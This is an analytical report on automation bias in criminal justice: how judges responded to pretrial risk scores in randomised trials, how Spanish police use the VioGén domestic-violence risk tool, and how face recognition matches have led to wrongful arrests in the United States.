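| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed, score hidden | Judge agreed, score shown | Influence |
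| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release without cash bail | 85.1% (510 of 599) | 88.6% (543 of 613) | 3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) | 8.3 points |
| All cases | 69.9% (659 of 943) | 75.5% (716 of 948) | 5.6 points |

The judge agreed with the recommendation 70 per cent of the time when she could not see it and about 75 per cent of the time when she could. Seeing the score therefore raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, and most of the agreement was not due to deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges who had the score followed it, but that is the rate without the score.

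This judge mostly did not follow harsh recommendations more readily than lenient ones, although fear of blame might lead judges to do so. Even when she could see a recommendation of cash bail, she rejected it nearly half the time. The score seemed to influence her more when it favoured bail (8.3 points) than when it favoured release (3.4), but with this many cases the difference could be due to chance.

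The two effects almost cancelled each other out. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases without the score and 25.6 per cent with it, so the totals alone would suggest that the score made no difference. In their early analysis, Imai and colleagues found hints of another offsetting pattern. With the score, the share of women who received cash bail fell from 21 to 16 per cent, while the share of men rose from 26 to 28 per cent. They treat the gender result as only suggestive, and they found no substantial effect on racial differences.

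### Whether the score made the judge more accurate

Accuracy was hard to measure because, when a judge imposes bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved without it. Randomising whether the judge saw the score let the researchers work around this. Suppose that 70 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released without bail. With randomisation, this number should be about the same whether or not the judge sees the score. If she releases 55 of the 70 without bail when she doesn't see the score and 58 when she does, the number who receive bail unnecessarily falls from 15 to 12. The researchers can't observe the 70, the 15 or the 12, but they can count the 55 and the 58, and the difference between those equals the reduction in unnecessary bail.

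The score changed some of the judge's decisions, but as far as the trial could detect, the changes did about as much harm as good. Her overall error rate did not change significantly, and neither did the share of defendants who received bail unnecessarily or the share she released who then missed court or faced a new accusation.

In this trial, the PSA alone proved unnecessarily harsh, recommending cash bail in 36 per cent of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked how bad an unnecessary bail decision would have to be, compared with a mistaken release, for the judge to be a better choice than the PSA alone. The data favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was at least about a third as bad as a release that led to a violent crime, or at least about 1.6 times as bad as one that led to a missed court date. Below those values the results were ambiguous, and the data did not favour the PSA alone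 at any value they tested.

In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Greiner suggested that the tool was set to be too harsh and that recalibration could fix this. The team also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a large language model from 2024, which also imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. That result is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

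The trial's main weakness is that, according to the Harvard Gazette, a single judge held all the analysed hearings, so it is good evidence about her but not about judges in general. She also saw the score in half her cases and may have applied what she learned from it in the other half, which would make its measured influence too small. The researchers assumed that this did not happen, and analysed only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how differences in judges' responsiveness could distort a tool's measured effect.

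### What the full trial added

In the final results, which Danser and colleagues reported in January 2024, the PSA moved decisions modestly but significantly towards its recommendations. The change was clearest among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity. Of these, 58 per cent were released on a promise to return when the judge had no printout, compared with 45 per cent when the judge had one. Most of those affected by the change had to pay bail of up to $500.

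Yet the trial found no significant change in new crime, missed court dates, days in pretrial detention or racial fairness. New criminal activity occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without it. Arnold Ventures helped pay for both the research and the tool, so the researchers had no obvious financial reason to prefer a disappointing result.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that bail would have changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants, who would have missed court or offended if released on a promise but not if they had to pay bail.

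The estimate of 5 per cent makes the trial's results on crime a poor test of deference. If the printout changed the decision for 13 in every 100 defendants, and 5 per cent of those 13 responded to bail, it would change the behaviour of fewer than one defendant in 100. A judge could therefore defer to the score to a worrying degree with little effect on the crime figures, so the evidence on deference has to come from the decisions themselves.

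### A second trial, without a hearing

By contrast, judges in the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues analysed in 2026 made the first decision on bail from an electronic file, with no hearing and no argument from either side. The trial covered 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up and, for a randomly chosen half of defendants, the PSA. With so little else to read, we might expect a judge to rely on the score.

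In Utah, the PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges imposed cash bail on about 80 per cent of those defendants when they could not see the recommendation and about 72 per cent when they could. Seeing the recommendation raised overall agreement between the judges and the PSA from about 42 to 48 per cent. That increase was almost the same as in Dane County, even though the judge there was more lenient than the PSA and the Utah judges were much harsher.

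Whether the change was an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks bail is. Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the PSA under many different assumptions about how much harm a new crime does and how much harm imposing bail does. The more harm they attributed to bail, the more often the decisions made with the PSA were better. Under other assumptions, they could not tell which were better. The choice is therefore partly a matter of values, and more data would not settle it.

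### Whether judges rely on scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk scores. They say the declining influence of Virginia's tool should ease lawyers' fears about automation bias, but they also call for studies over longer periods. The trials support them on the narrow question of who makes the decision, since judges who reject half the recommendations for bail, or most of the recommendations for release, are still deciding for themselves.

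The conclusion covers few tools, however, and nearly all the evidence comes from American courts. The tools were also mediocre predictors, and complacency usually develops when a system is nearly always right. Judges who see many defendants rated low-risk miss court are regularly reminded that the scores can be wrong. With a more accurate tool, such as the research model that Kleinberg and colleagues built, judges would be reminded less often and might come to check the scores less, though we cannot tell from the trials whether they would.

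Averages can also hide differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, which includes a survey of judges, reports that their use of risk assessment varies widely and that they disagree about its place in sentencing. If one judge followed every score and nine ignored them, the average influence would look small, but the scores would in effect decide the first judge's cases. A court can check for this by calculating the score's influence separately for each judge, if each hears enough cases.

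If the PSA barely distinguished risk in Dane County, judges should have given it almost no weight, and even its small influence was too large. In that case, the defendants with a score of 5 who had to pay bail because of the printout were victims of automation bias, even though the judges remained independent in most other cases. The judges were not necessarily careless, since nobody had yet collected local evidence on how well the score worked.

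Defendants did not always benefit when judges departed from the score, either. Some of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode the algorithm for reasons that had little to do with risk. In Kentucky, a Black defendant with a moderate score could stay in jail because a judge disregarded a recommendation to release him. A rule that only warned judges against trusting the tool too much would not have helped him.

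## Police and prison staff with risk scores

Spanish police reportedly keep the score they receive in domestic violence cases about 95 per cent of the time, whereas the judges in the American trials agreed with theirs in half to three-quarters of cases. However, the Spanish figure is old, and the rules prevent Spanish officers from recording some kinds of disagreement.

### From the questionnaire to the courtroom

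Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will do so again. It covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police. When a woman reports abuse, an officer interviews her and completes a form. The 2019 version has 35 risk indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon or has shown extreme jealousy. Under the current rules, set out in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the officer must fill in the form, never the victim, and should try to check her account against witnesses, documents and other sources.

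The software adds up a weight for each indicator that is present:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅x₃₅

Each x is 1 if the officer marks the indicator as present and 0 if not. The ministry has not released the exact current formula, but *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reproduces the cut-offs for an earlier version. The table lists them with the share of active cases at each level in 2021 and the time limits for reassessment before the 2025 overhaul.

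| Risk level | Score, earlier version | Active cases, 2021 | Reassessment within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | Up to 9.353 | 45.3% | 90 days |
| Low | Up to 21.886 | 41.8% | 60 days |
| Medium | Up to 34.715 | 12.0% | 30 days |
| High | Up to 45.284 | 0.8% | 7 days |
| Extreme | Above 45.284 | 0.02% | 72 hours |

Suppose a woman's answers add up to 21, which makes her low risk, and the indicator for extreme jealousy has a weight of 2 (an invented figure). If the officer also marks that indicator, the woman moves to medium risk and the police must reassess her in half the time.

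When the developers chose the cut-offs, they aimed to miss few repeat attacks at the lowest level, place most serious cases above medium risk, and keep the number of women at each level in proportion to the resources available. An officer who accepts a "low" rating is therefore accepting both a forecast and a judgment about how much protection the police can provide.

A woman at the lower risk levels mainly receives follow-up calls. At higher levels the police patrol near her home, offer her access to a shelter and monitor the man's movements, and in extreme cases they guard her around the clock. Since 2019 the software has also run a second calculation, the H scale, to detect signs that the man might kill her. If it detects them, it marks the case "of special relevance" and alerts the judge and prosecutor.

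The officer can raise the risk level the software produces but cannot lower it. The result then goes into the police file that the judge reads when deciding on a restraining order. The ministry's manual for officers, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), describes the assessment as an aid to a professional's decision and warns that it never proves the reported facts.

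Some judges have nevertheless relied on it. Stefany González Escarraman went to the police in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. According to a 2024 New York Times investigation, a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2018, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a judge let a father keep seeing his two daughters, partly because the police had assessed the risk as low. He killed both girls. Judges are supposed to provide a second check on the police, but they add little protection if they rely on the same score.

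### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Eticas traces the figure to a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona. *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (Zurita Bayona, 2013) gives his workplace as the Interior Ministry's security secretariat, which runs VioGén. AlgorithmWatch repeated the number in 2020 as the finding of a 2014 study. The New York Times attributed it to officials in 2024, but by January 2025 the newspaper was presenting it as its own finding, in an article republished as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officials may have had newer data, but neither Times article mentions any. The only traceable source is now twelve years old and predates the forms introduced in 2016 and 2019 as well as the 2025 overhaul.

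Eticas also restates the finding that officers keep the score in 95 per cent of cases as 95 per cent of officers choosing not to change it, which is a different claim. Every officer might raise the score in one case in twenty, or a few might raise it in many cases while the rest never do. Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their judgment to the system. That may be right, but Eticas doesn't compare the figure with what officers would have decided without the score.

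The ban on lowering a score also inflates the recorded agreement rate. Suppose officers working alone would choose a higher level than the software in 5 per cent of cases and a lower one in 10 per cent. They would agree with the software in 85 per cent of cases, but the records would show 95 per cent.

Officers can also influence the result by deciding which indicators are present. The current rules let them repeat the first assessment as many times as necessary within 72 hours to fill in missing information. An officer who thinks a risk level is wrong could reconsider a doubtful answer about jealousy, and the new result would not count as an override. *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género* (San Martín Segura, 2023) presents VioGén as an example of technology that structures police discretion. Officers exercise much of that discretion in their answers, so comparing successive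 versions of each form would reveal more of it than counting overrides.

At a rate of 5 per cent, officers would have raised the risk level in about 3,500 of the roughly 69,000 active cases in 2021. Only about 8,900 women were at medium risk or above, so even rare overrides could make a large difference to who receives the most protection.

### Fifty-five deaths among 98

The New York Times examined reports by a Spanish judicial agency on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of them (56 per cent) as being at negligible or low risk. An error rate for VioGén would also have to take account of the women rated at those levels who survived.

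In 2021, 87 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest risk levels. If the scores had nothing to do with killings, we would expect about 85 of the 98 deaths at those levels and about 13 at medium risk or above. The actual numbers were 55 and 43. This comparison is rough because the killings span many years, but Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, who study predictive policing at two universities in Valencia, found the same pattern. In cases from 2013 to 2015, the share of women killed rose from 0.01 per cent at the lowest level to 0.32 per cent towards the top.

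A killing after a "low" score does not prove that the forecast was wrong, because a low score still implies some risk. Also, if patrols save some women at the higher risk levels, a larger share of the remaining deaths will be at the lower ones. The ministry adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

VioGén's main score predicts any new abuse, not only killings, so repeat attacks are a better test of it than killings alone. According to the ministry, about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. These figures exclude women who were attacked again but did not return to the police.

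That gap may matter most for women born abroad. They are overrepresented at the lower risk levels, and the ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after the first. Yet Martínez Garay and colleagues found that, relative to population, about five times as many foreign-born as Spanish-born women were killed by men after going to the police. The researchers suspect that foreign-born women may be attacked just as often but return to the police less. If so, the system has been wrongly treating a lack of new reports as a sign of lower risk.

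The 55 deaths are also weak evidence of whether officers deferred to the software, because the count does not show which risk levels they changed or what they knew at the time. Lobna Hemid's case suggests that human review can fail before a score exists. In January 2022 she told police near Madrid that her husband regularly beat her, and VioGén rated her as low risk. Neighbours had heard her screams, and administrators at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they told the newspaper that the police never interviewed them. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Officers could have rejected the score, but they had gathered little information that would have given them a reason to do so.

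### The defence of VioGén

VioGén's defenders argue that the alternative was worse. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who helped develop it, says investigations used to depend on the individual officer's experience, and that the system helps when a young, inexperienced officer sees a victim late at night. A 2017 study by the ministry psychologist Juan José López Ossorio and his team put VioGén's AUC between 0.658 and 0.8, which compares well with the American bail tools. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent since 2007. This is weaker evidence, because Spain also changed its laws and policing, and it would be unethical to withhold protection from a control group.

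Martínez Garay and colleagues think the system works reasonably well and that critics expect the impossible from it. About 16 of the women killed each year had reported abuse. The H scale would flag at most 13 of them, but in 2024 it had flagged about 11,000 cases. If judges jailed the man in every flagged case, they would lock up about 846 men for each killing they might prevent (11,000 ÷ 13). The researchers conclude that the warning can justify more police protection but not pretrial detention.

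The same reasoning supports letting officers raise a score but not lower it, since an unnecessary patrol does less harm than a missed attack. But patrols are limited, so an officer who raises one woman's score may leave less protection for another. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that his teams receive about 20 new cases a day and could not protect every victim.

### What changed in 2025

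The government announced VioGén-2 in January 2025, and its rules took effect on 30 June. Officials called it a long-planned update. VioGén-2 abolished the "negligible" level, partly because the ministry accepted that some women with that label had later suffered serious attacks. It also requires officers to give victims a record of their risk level and the main reasons for it. Before this change, 35 per cent of 31 women interviewed for Eticas' *VioGén Adversarial Audit* (2024) said that nobody had told them their score.

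The change in levels may be smaller than it looks. Low-risk cases are now split by whether a court order is in force. Police must reassess low-risk women without one within 90 days, the same limit that applied to the old "negligible" level.

Officers still cannot lower a score. They can raise one if they have seen signs of danger that the form does not cover, and in later reassessments they should also consider information from other institutions. Under the rules, the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but an officer who thinks the level is too high cannot reduce it. The protection for each level is compulsory, so the score sets a minimum that the officer can only add to. VioGén-2 does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change as it operates.

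Oversight may improve most if officers get better access to information from outside the police. In May 2026 the ministry signed an agreement to bring the Madrid region's services into VioGén (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad*, 2026). A social worker who has known a family for years could tell an officer something that a single interview would not reveal, giving the officer a reason to raise the score.

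### Basque police, Catalan prisons and a Dutch tool

Basque police use a separate 20-question tool, the EPV-R, and they too can raise its result but not lower it. In AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, a chief inspector says officers "normally increase" the risk level. If he is right, the ban on lowering scores cannot by itself explain why other Spanish police seldom change them. But the force does not record these increases, so nobody can check his claim.

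Basque officers would have good reason to intervene, because a preliminary study in 2022 found that the EPV-R rated 53 per cent of severe cases as low risk at one cut-off. Julián García, a former investigating judge in the Basque Country, remembers a woman whose partner watched her home and rang her bell at night. The tool had rated the risk as low, but he granted her a protection order. He thought the tool gave too much weight to weapons and physical violence.

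Comparable figures for prison and probation staff are scarce. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, since 2009, and Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* says it influences parole. The psychologist Ujué Agudo tested how people respond to a similar system. She told AlgorithmWatch that participants did not blindly follow wrong advice, but that it made them doubt themselves and change their answers. She also found that people given the options low, medium and high tended to choose medium. Her experiment shows how RisCanvi could influence prison staff, but it did not measure how often they override it.

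Police do not use every tool available to them. The Dutch police dropped an algorithm for predicting violence in 2023, after doubts about its usefulness. NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023) reports that it was unclear whether officers were still using it.

### Why officers may change scores less often than judges

The ban on lowering scores is the only explanation that needs no experiment, because the rule itself stops officers from acting on any disagreement that would lower a score. The size of its effect is unknown because nobody has counted how often Spanish officers wanted a lower level.

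Heavy workload is a plausible reason for officers to rely on the software. This explanation has been partly tested, though not on these officers, and the laboratory evidence on multitasking and time pressure is mixed. A Spanish police union says that some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites a 2020 claim that officers relied more on the software as their workload grew during the pandemic, but says that it has no data on how workload affects women's protection.

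Fear of blame fits the evidence less well. It explains the high rate of agreement only if officers think that following the official score will protect them. Otherwise, officers who worry about blame should raise more scores, because nobody is likely to accuse the police of protecting a woman too much. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on such systems, says that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". But after Escarraman's death, her family won a verdict in 2020 against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately, so following the score did not protect the authorities as a whole. General research on how people blame inaction does not show what Spanish officers expect.

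Rank may matter too, although this appears to be untested. Unlike judges, who are independent, police officers follow the ministry's instructions and answer to superiors. An officer who cannot arrange the protection that a risk level requires must record the problem and refer it to a superior. Raising a score can therefore mean asking a superior for staff who are already busy.

Officers may also have less independent information than judges. This seems the most important difference, though it too is untested. A bail judge hears from lawyers who did not calculate the score, while a Spanish officer often has only the interview that produced it. A frightened woman's incomplete answers can therefore distort the score and mislead the officer checking it. More than 80 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, including ambiguous questions and having to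 answer while in shock. The women came through a survivors' network, so the percentage may not hold for all victims. One woman, Luz, told the New York Times that VioGén repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was ashamed to tell the whole story to police officers she knew. Her rating rose to extreme only after she worked with a specialist lawyer.

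## Face recognition matches and arrests

A detective with a face recognition match can usually look for other evidence, and many American police forces tell detectives to find it before they arrest anyone. Detectives have still arrested people based on little more than a match, including at least three who lived hundreds of miles from the crime.

### From a camera still to an arrest

A search begins with a probe image, the picture of the person police want to identify, such as the still from the pharmacy camera. An officer or analyst may choose the still and the database, and may edit the image before the search, according to a primer from NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. The software converts the face into a template, a mathematical representation of its features, and produces the candidate list by comparing it with the templates in the database. Those templates may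 come from booking photographs, driving licences, passports and visas, or pictures private companies have gathered from the internet.

Someone then compares the candidates with the probe image and picks one or rejects them all. Police usually describe the pick as a lead, a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest him. The detective should then look for corroboration and, if she finds enough, can ask a judge for an arrest warrant. The judge must find probable cause, the American standard of reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed the crime, and normally relies on the detective's sworn statement. If she writes only that police "identified" Farrow, the judge cannot know that they did so by matching one still to the third face on a list.

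Several people have a chance to stop a mistake, but each relies on what the previous person passed on. For example, a detective may not know that an analyst sharpened the still, even though this could have changed which faces the search returned.

### When the culprit is not in the database

Many face recognition systems return the most similar faces in their database, whether or not the right one is among them. If the burglar has no photograph in the database, everyone on the list is an innocent person who looks like him. Suppose police run 100 searches with such a system, and the culprit is in the database in 60 of them. In the other 40, the system lists only innocent people.

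| | Culprit in database | Culprit not in database | All searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Officer picks the culprit | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Officer picks an innocent person | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Officer picks nobody | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The officers pick someone 75 times, and a third of those picks (25) are wrong. They are still good at comparing faces, since 50 of their 55 picks are right when the culprit is in the database. The other 20 wrong picks come from the 40 searches where the culprit is not in the database. The officers should pick nobody in those searches, but the candidate list does not show them which searches those are.

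The share of wrong picks also changes with the crimes police investigate. Suppose the culprit is in the database in only 30 of 100 searches, perhaps because most offenders come from out of state. Officers with the same skill would then make 25 correct picks and 37.5 wrong ones on average, so 60 per cent of their picks would be wrong. Police seldom know how often the culprit is in their database, because they find out only in the cases they solve.

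Searching a larger database makes it more likely that the culprit is there, but it also turns up closer lookalikes. The closest wrong match among ten thousand faces may resemble the culprit only loosely, while the closest among ten million could look like his brother. Setting a minimum similarity score, so that the system can return nobody, would prevent some false matches, but police would also miss some real culprits whose faces the camera captured poorly.

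### What people see when software has already answered

People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites error rates of up to 20 per cent, even with high-quality photographs taken in similar lighting, with similar poses and expressions. The candidate lists produced by face recognition software are harder, because the software has already left out people who look obviously different. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces and more than 60 per cent of the time with children's.

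Trained passport officers, who used the system daily, did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, so some people can do the task well, but daily use alone had not taught the officers to do so. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* examined which staff an agency should choose for the task. A detective who occasionally reviews a list is probably more like the students than the examiners.

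The detective also knows what the software found, and this can change how alike two faces look to her. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some volunteers first saw a decision, attributed to either a computer or a human, about whether the two faces belonged to the same person. These decisions shifted the volunteers' ratings, and the source made no difference, even though the volunteers trusted people more than computers to identify faces.

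Telling people to ignore the software may not help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a fictitious algorithm labelled pairs of faces. Its labels were correct in 60 per cent of trials, wrong in 20 per cent and "unresolved" in the rest. Participants were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when told to ignore the labels.

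A candidate's background can have the same effect as a confidence score. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, an experiment published in 2025, participants acted as facial examiners and compared a criminal's photograph with three candidates. In one task, the researchers randomly gave each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score. In another, they randomly described the candidates as having committed similar crimes, having been in prison when this crime happened, or having served in the military. This information couldn't help participants find the right face, but it influenced how similar the faces seemed and whom they chose. A detective who searches booking photographs already knows that everyone on the list has been arrested, and Farrow's entry would show an arrest for shoplifting.

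People also seem to defer more to the algorithm when a face is harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm's decision when the faces were masked. Burglars often cover their faces too, which leaves the software less of the face to compare. Time pressure made people rely more on automation in the 2025 face matching study, but it did not make the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment abandon correct answers more often.

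These findings do not show that people would do better without the software. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) notes that modern systems are often much better than the average person, and in several experiments correct advice improved people's accuracy. But like the aid in Skitka's simulated flights, the software can help people overall and still make them worse at catching its errors. Most of these experiments had people judge whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border officer must, and did not measure how often detectives arrest the wrong person.

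### Second opinions and fingerprint examiners

Knowing the first reviewer's decision can bias a second reviewer. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), participants who learned an earlier reviewer's decision moved towards it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had invented the reviewer and described him as a super-recogniser, someone with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Participants who were better at recognising faces were no less susceptible. Clear video generally made participants more accurate, but the researchers found no significant evidence that it weakened the bias. The EU's two-person check on some identifications would therefore be more useful if the second person did not know the first person's answer.

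Fingerprint examiners have far more training in comparison than most detectives, but similar lists of candidates still influence them. In 2012 Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist, and three colleagues published an experiment in which 23 examiners compared crime-scene prints with candidates from a database search. The researchers inserted 3,680 lists into the examiners' ordinary work and varied where the matching print appeared. Examiners missed the match more often when it was low on the list. They also wrongly identified prints near the top more often than those lower down, sometimes when the correct print was further down the list.

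The examiners believed these were real cases, so the usual doubt about whether people take laboratory tasks seriously does not apply. Some researchers want to hide ranks and scores from the person making the comparison. The rank has some value, since a good algorithm usually puts the right print first. But an examiner who lets the rank influence her comparison and then reports a match has treated the algorithm's result as her own judgment.

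### Live face recognition in London

Live face recognition scans passers-by and alerts officers when a face resembles someone on a watchlist. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials for an independent report published in 2019. The system produced 46 alerts, and officers judged 26 of them credible enough to justify a stop. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks confirmed eight of those matches and showed that the other 14 were wrong.

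The officers rejected 20 alerts, and nobody could check whether those alerts were wrong. If they all were, only eight of the 42 alerts with a known or presumed outcome were right (19 per cent), compared with 36 per cent among the people officers stopped. Review would then have nearly doubled the share of correct matches, but officers still stopped the wrong person more often than the right one. Fussey and Murray also saw a presumption in favour of intervening once the system had raised an alert.

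The technology has improved since then. By the force's own count, its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and gave ten false alerts. This low error rate means fewer innocent people get stopped, but it also makes complacency more likely. A wrong arrest warrant can take months to undo, while a wrong stop in the street can end within minutes if the person shows identification.

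### Why a witness may add little

Detectives often show the photograph selected by the software to a witness, usually in a lineup with five others. If the witness picks it, that is weaker confirmation of the match than it appears, because the software selected the face for its resemblance to the culprit, and an honest witness with a good memory may pick it for the same reason. The other five people only had to fit a general description.

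Multiplied by ten, the earlier example has officers making 750 picks, of which 500 are culprits and 250 are innocent. Suppose, using invented rates, that a witness picks a real culprit 70 per cent of the time and an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time, but would pick an innocent suspect who was not a lookalike only 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also, again with invented rates, that phone records place 90 per cent of culprits and 2 per cent of innocent suspects near the scene.

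| Further evidence | Culprits it points to | Innocent people it points to | Share innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 250 | 33% |
| Witness picks the suspect | 350 | 125 | 26% |
| Witness picks the suspect, if innocent suspects were not lookalikes | 350 | 25 | 7% |
| Phone was near the scene | 450 | 5 | 1% |

The witness's identification would be strong evidence against someone who had come under suspicion for another reason, but it rules out few of the mistaken matches from a face search, because the search picks people who look like the burglar. Phone records are better evidence because looking like the burglar doesn't make someone's phone more likely to have been near the pharmacy. They would be weaker if every suspect lived in the same street.

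Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search led to her and the victim picked her photograph from a lineup. She spent ten hours in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. In a brief in her case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) called an identification based solely on a face search result "inherently suggestive".

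Some people who confirm a face recognition match did not witness the crime. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches after a security contractor who had only watched the video picked him from a lineup. A letter from the ACLU (2026) to a Maryland police chief concerns Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident who spent months in jail in Maryland although she had never been there. A bank investigator had compared photographs after the software suggested her. The contractor and the investigator had only the images to go on, so they were judging the same evidence as the software.

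### Arrests without independent evidence

*Arrested by AI*, a January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation by Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer, found 23 police departments with records detailed enough to show how detectives used face recognition. Fifteen of these had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

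The practice was widespread among the departments the reporters could examine. The 65 per cent is a share of departments, not of arrests after a match, and a department counted even if most of its detectives followed the rules. Departments that keep good records may also differ from the rest. An arrest without corroboration can still be of the right person, and such arrests are one way detectives learn to stop looking for other evidence.

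A judge may never hear some of the facts in a case like Robert Dillon's. Dillon lives in Fort Myers, Florida, some 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, where police were investigating an incident at a McDonald's. Waagmeester (2026) reports in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* that the face recognition match was made in 2023 and Dillon was arrested eight months later. He is now suing several law enforcement agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

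The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon, alleges that the officer who swore the warrant application left out facts he knew: that the probe image was of poor quality, that a database of licence plate sightings showed no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident, that Dillon had firmly denied being there, and that he looked different from the suspect in distinctive ways. The complaint also says the application did not explain how a man from Fort Myers could be a "regular" at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach.

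No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. No single fact would have cleared him, since he could have travelled in someone else's car. But if the allegations are true, the judge who signed the warrant had the authority to stop the arrest but lacked the information to do so. The detective was not rushed, since eight months passed between the match and the arrest.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. WDAY, a Fargo television station, reported that a face search had pointed to her and that a detective then compared the suspect with her driving licence and social media photographs. He concluded that her features, build and hair matched. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas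 Eve. The detective had checked the software's result only by comparing her appearance again, although the bank records already existed.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count is not a reliable basis for calling such arrests very rare, even though police have used the technology in hundreds of thousands of cases, according to NACDL. Nobody has audited those cases, and defendants who never learn of the search cannot blame it. Some innocent people also plead guilty to get out of jail, and police would record those arrests as successes. The illustrative error rate of one pick in three is not a rate of wrongful arrests either, because detectives drop many leads after investigating them.

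### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match proceed. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, though news reports differ on the date. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He says Kilmer relied solely on face recognition, although department policy treated a match only as a lead.

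Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case. He claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued for damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

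The ruling came early in the case, when a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would justify a claim. Nobody has yet proved that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and he may be able to raise immunity again once the evidence has been gathered. The ruling also does not bind other judges, because it comes from a single trial court.

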